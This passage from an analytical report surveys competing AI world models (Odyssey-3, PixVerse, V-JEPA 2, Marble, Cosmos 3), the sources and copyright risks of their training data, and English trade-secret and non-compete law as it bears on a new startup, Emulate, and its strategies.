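The robot demonstrations are the most impressive evidence for it. *Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base* (Popa, 2026) reported that Odyssey adapted the model to robot arms with tens of hours of demonstrations, and that the arms recovered from mistakes the demonstrations didn't contain, such as a missed grasp. A driving policy trained on about 20 hours of data steered a car on real roads in India. Flexion, a humanoid robot company, built policies on the model that coped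 with lighting changes that made the comparison policies fail. All of these results come from Odyssey, which chose what to show.

Odyssey-3 Pro, the more accurate version of Odyssey-3, has the highest score on the leaderboard of Physics-IQ Verified, which tests how well a model continues videos of real physics experiments. But that score, 66.1, uses the best of eight attempts at each task. A model with a 30 per cent chance of getting an experiment right would have a 94 per cent chance of getting it right at least once in eight independent attempts. A robot can't pick the best of eight predictions this way, because the events it is predicting haven't happened yet. Odyssey-3 also came first in three of the four categories of another benchmark, WorldMark, but Odyssey ran that evaluation itself.

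Odyssey told an Amazon conference that it had licensed the model to more than ten major companies in robotics and related fields within two months. This is the best sign so far that businesses want these models, although some of the licences may be cheap trials. Odyssey's early sales are awkward for Emulate, which would be approaching the same customers later and has no model to show them yet.

PixVerse, a Chinese startup backed by Alibaba, is a stronger competitor in entertainment. DoNews' *1.5亿用户、4000万美元ARR，爱诗科技迈入AI视频“决赛圈”* (2026) reports that PixVerse's R1 model generates 1080p video while the user types new instructions. PixVerse cut the noise-removal steps from more than 50 to between one and four. The second version, R2, came out on 23 September with trial rooms for games, interactive film and digital characters, according to 爱范儿's *爱诗科技PixVerse R2 破解Scaling难题* (2026).

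PixVerse has more than 15 million monthly users and had passed $40 million in annual recurring revenue by October 2025. That revenue predates R1, so it reflects demand for the company's video tools rather than for generated worlds. But 财新网's *爱诗科技C轮融资29.8亿元 AI视频模型加注实时交互* (2026) reports that PixVerse wants people to interact with videos as they watch. It already has an audience to try this on. R1's main weakness is that typed instructions are too imprecise for training robots. A user can type "make it rain" to change the scene, but a robot needs to learn what happens when it turns its wrist by ten degrees.

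### Predicting descriptions instead of pictures

AMI Labs is betting that predicting pixels is a mistake. Its founder, Yann LeCun, has argued for years that nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, and that a model shouldn't try. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns each picture x into a list of numbers, s = E(x), and a predictor P works only with these lists:

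ŝ_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t)

error = |ŝ_{t+1} − s_{t+1}|

Here s_t describes the present scene, a_t is the action, and ŝ_{t+1} is the predicted description of the next scene. Training reduces the distance between the predicted description and the description of the actual next scene. Because the model doesn't have to generate an image of the tree, its description can omit details such as the leaves.

This creates a new problem called collapse. If the encoder gave every picture the same description, the predictions would be perfectly accurate but useless. Meta's JEPA models avoid this by using a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder to produce the correct answers, so training can't simply make those answers easier to predict.

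Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, provides the strongest evidence for the approach. The model first trained on more than a million hours of internet video, learning to predict descriptions of the parts hidden from it. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on 62 hours of robot recordings. To move an arm, the system turns a picture of the desired result into a description and searches for the actions whose predicted outcome comes closest to it. It carries out the first action and plans again. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. Planning each action took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a planner that used an early Cosmos video model.

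Sixteen seconds is still far too slow for most work, and the system was sensitive to the camera's position. The results also came from Meta, not AMI Labs. Another drawback of a JEPA model for a company selling simulations is that nobody can watch its predictions. In the Veo study, people could see the simulated robot closing a laptop on a pair of scissors. A JEPA model's description might have left out the scissors, and the developer could not easily have noticed.

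### Scenes that stay put

World Labs' Marble builds a 3D scene and saves it in a file, either as Gaussian splats (huge numbers of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs) or as a mesh of triangles like those in ordinary games. The computer draws the scene from that file, as a game engine does, so nothing changes while the user looks away.

The best evidence for Marble is that people can download its scenes and load them into existing game engines and robot simulators. Its weakness is that a simulator can't determine from shape alone how heavy a mug is or whether a cupboard opens. A mug and the table under it may even be one continuous surface. Somebody has to separate the objects and give them weight, friction and moving parts before a robot can practise with them. *How a Chinese physical AI start-up's new paradigm bypasses US road maps* (Feng, 2026) covers Fysics AI, a Shanghai startup trying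 to supply the missing physics with a world model that the company says obeys real physical laws.

### Models built for robots

Nvidia's Cosmos 3 combines several kinds of prediction in one family of models. According to Nvidia, forward dynamics predicts the video that follows from given images and controls. Inverse dynamics infers the action behind a visible change, much as Genie 1's latent action model did. The policy mode produces movements from images and an instruction. Developers can use the same model to generate training data or to start building a robot's controller, according to Nvidia's guide to its open models.

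Around the time of its release, Cosmos 3 ranked first on RoboArena, where several laboratories compare robot policies on real hardware. But RoboArena uses one type of robot arm, so the ranking doesn't show how well Cosmos would control a humanoid. Robot makers still have to adapt the model to their machines.

Cosmos is a difficult competitor because Nvidia gives it away and earns its money from chips. Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, doubts that open models running on the robot will win. He expects robots to rely on larger models in the cloud, because the best models won't fit on a robot's own hardware. Cameron sells access to a cloud model, so he has an interest in this being true. There are good reasons to run the model on the robot if it has to react instantly in a factory or work in a house with bad internet.

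Embo (2026) plans to train one model from scratch on internet video, refine it with experience from its own humanoid robots, and let it practise in imagined scenes. Its founders' Dreamer 4 is the strongest evidence that such practice can work, but it only played Minecraft. Embo has published no robot results. It also has to run a fleet of humanoids, which break and need people to look after them.

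### Google's resources and a newcomer's

Google has its own chips, paying subscribers and more than 90 main contributors to Genie 4. It can also spread the cost of training across several products. Hadsell and colleagues built Genie 4 on Gemini Omni, which Google already needed for other products. Emulate would have to train a large base model itself or start from someone else's.

Google's biggest advantage may be YouTube. CNBC reported in 2025 that the site held about 20 billion videos and that Google used some of them to train Gemini and its video generator Veo. One estimate in that report put 1 per cent of the collection at 2.3 billion minutes, or about 38 million hours. V-JEPA 2 was trained on just over one million hours. Google hasn't disclosed whether it trained the recent Genie models on YouTube, but no startup could assemble such a collection.

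A new company has the advantage of doing one thing. Google has to divide its chips among Genie, search, Gemini and Veo, and Genie will get fewer if the other products need them more. Emulate could give nearly all its computing power to world models, and $700 million would probably pay for one serious attempt to build a leading model.

Emulate could also sell to companies that don't want to depend on Google, such as Waymo's competitors and rival AI laboratories, though Odyssey, Runway and Nvidia could do the same. Odyssey had 55 employees a few months before it released Odyssey-3, so a small team can evidently build a competitive model.

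### Who owns the training data?

A world model needs an enormous amount of ordinary video and a much smaller amount with recorded actions. V-JEPA 2 used 62 hours of robot recordings and more than 16,000 times as much ordinary video. At the $100 an hour assumed in the earlier budget, the robot recordings would have cost $6,200. A commercial model for several types of robot would need far more of these recordings, but the ordinary video would probably still cost more.

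Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that AI companies were paying video creators $1 to $4 a minute for unused footage. At those prices, a million hours would cost $60 million to $240 million. The illustrative budget's $20 million for licensed video would buy 83,000 to 333,000 hours. That is several times what Genie 1 used after filtering, but well short of V-JEPA 2's collection.

Copying videos from the internet without paying is cheaper, and early developers did this widely. Cameron acknowledged that such training is now the subject of lawsuits. People who upload to YouTube generally keep their copyright and grant YouTube a licence, and the site's terms forbid others to scrape it. In 2024, 404 Media published internal messages showing Nvidia staff had downloaded huge numbers of videos, including from YouTube, for a project called Cosmos. Nvidia said it complied with copyright law, but a YouTube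 creator sued it within weeks.

The film studios' cases may matter more, because the studios can afford to litigate to a final ruling. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025. Three months later, they and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, a Chinese company whose Hailuo service generates video. These cases concern both copying films for training and generating recognisable characters. The second issue would affect Emulate even if it licensed all its training data, since users of Project Genie made imitations of Nintendo games almost immediately.

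British copyright law may limit how Emulate trains its models, because the exception for analysing text and data with a computer covers only non-commercial research. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court ruled in November 2025 that an image model which doesn't store copies of its training pictures is not an infringing copy. But Getty had dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain, so the court didn't decide whether a company may train such a model on copyrighted work there. A British startup has some reason to train abroad, where most of the chips are, but it would then have to comply with local law.

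Licensed game data avoids much of this uncertainty. Dina (2026), in *Worldmodeldata raises £7M to train AI on video games*, describes a Cambridge startup that licenses material from games built on the Unreal and Unity engines. It supplies video with the player's inputs and the underlying 3D state, matched frame by frame. Genie 1 had to infer players' actions from video, but a model trained on this data would have the actual button presses. The 3D state also records where objects are while they are out of sight, which could help train a model to remember them.

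A model trained on game footage would learn unrealistic physics along with useful rules, since a game character may survive a ten-metre fall or push a crate that weighs nothing. Worldmodeldata had signed no customers by July 2026, so there is no public evidence of how much its data helps. General Intuition has more game footage through Medal, the clip-sharing service it grew out of.

To collect training data for robots, some developers pay workers to wear cameras at work, which Cameron admitted sounds dystopian. Odyssey combines this footage with internet video and simulated physics. Emulate will probably need a similar mixture if it wants to serve robot makers.

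### What the founders may take with them

The founders can't take Google's videos, code or trained models. British law normally gives an employer the copyright in what employees write, and the rights to what they invent, as part of their normal duties. The founders can write new code for a method that Google has published, unless Google has patented it.

What the former DeepMind researchers remember from their work there is harder to classify. The leading English case is *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986). Fowler, a sales manager, left a company that sold fresh chickens from refrigerated vans and started a rival business on the same routes. His former employer objected to him using what he knew about its customers, routes and prices. The Court of Appeal allowed it, holding that former employees must keep trade secrets but may use the skill and knowledge that have become part of doing the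 job, unless a valid contract term prevents it.

Regulations from 2018 define a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the field, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps by its holder to protect it. Parker-Holder's sense of which research ideas are promising is clearly skill. The exact mixture of videos used to train Genie 3 is probably a trade secret, even if he remembers it without having copied a file. Knowledge of failed experiments is harder to classify. A general view that some approach tends to drift is likely to count as experience, but a remembered list of settings and results may not. Investors who are paying for the founders' knowledge of Google's failed experiments are therefore paying partly for information that Emulate may not be free to use. Nobody has publicly accused the founders of taking anything.

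Contracts can also delay departing researchers. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had paid non-competes lasting six months for some staff in Britain and up to a year for some senior researchers. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director then at Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees were contacting him in despair about their notice periods and non-competes. Google said it used such contracts selectively to protect its legitimate interests. California, where many of Google's other AI researchers work, generally doesn't enforce non-competes.

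An English court will enforce a non-compete only if it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. A year is a long time in this field, since Genie 3 came only eight months after Genie 2. That pace would make a year-long clause more valuable to Google, but it would also let a researcher argue that the secrets would be outdated before the year ended.

The terms of the Emulate founders' contracts with Google are unknown. Parker-Holder was still speaking for Google in May 2026 and Emulate existed by August, so a one-year non-compete, if he had one, would last until at least the spring of 2027. Either he had a shorter restriction or none, Google released him from it, or Emulate can't yet do everything it plans. Contracts often also stop people from recruiting former colleagues for some months. This could hinder Emulate more than a non-compete, because its most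 useful recruits are still on the Genie team.

### Strategies that remain open

Emulate's most promising plan looks like building a general simulator and adapting it to each customer's robots. Experiments on real hardware support this approach, Odyssey has found licensees for something similar, and the founders know the technology. Emulate would have to be more accurate than Odyssey and offer enough to justify its price when Cosmos is free. Its best opportunity is probably in simulating contact between objects, which is still a weak point of both Genie 3 and the open models. Robot makers would pay for a model that reliably predicted whether a grasp would hold, even if it rendered scenery poorly.

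Emulate's other serious option is to sell training environments for AI agents, probably to laboratories that compete with Google. This plan is riskier because it is still unproven that skills learned in Genie worlds transfer outside them. Both plans could use the same model, so Emulate wouldn't have to choose between them until it had something to sell.

Emulate could also start from an open model and spend its money on data and physics instead of training a model from scratch. That would be cheaper and faster, but it would be hard to explain why the company needed $700 million. Combining live video with a stored 3D scene might fix the memory problem in Genie and its imitators, if Emulate could keep the two consistent.

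Selling worlds directly to the public looks like the weakest plan. Google can include Genie in a subscription that people buy for other reasons, PixVerse already has millions of users, and each hour of play is still expensive to serve. A startup could succeed with a game that people love, but the founders' published work gives no particular reason to expect one from Emulate.
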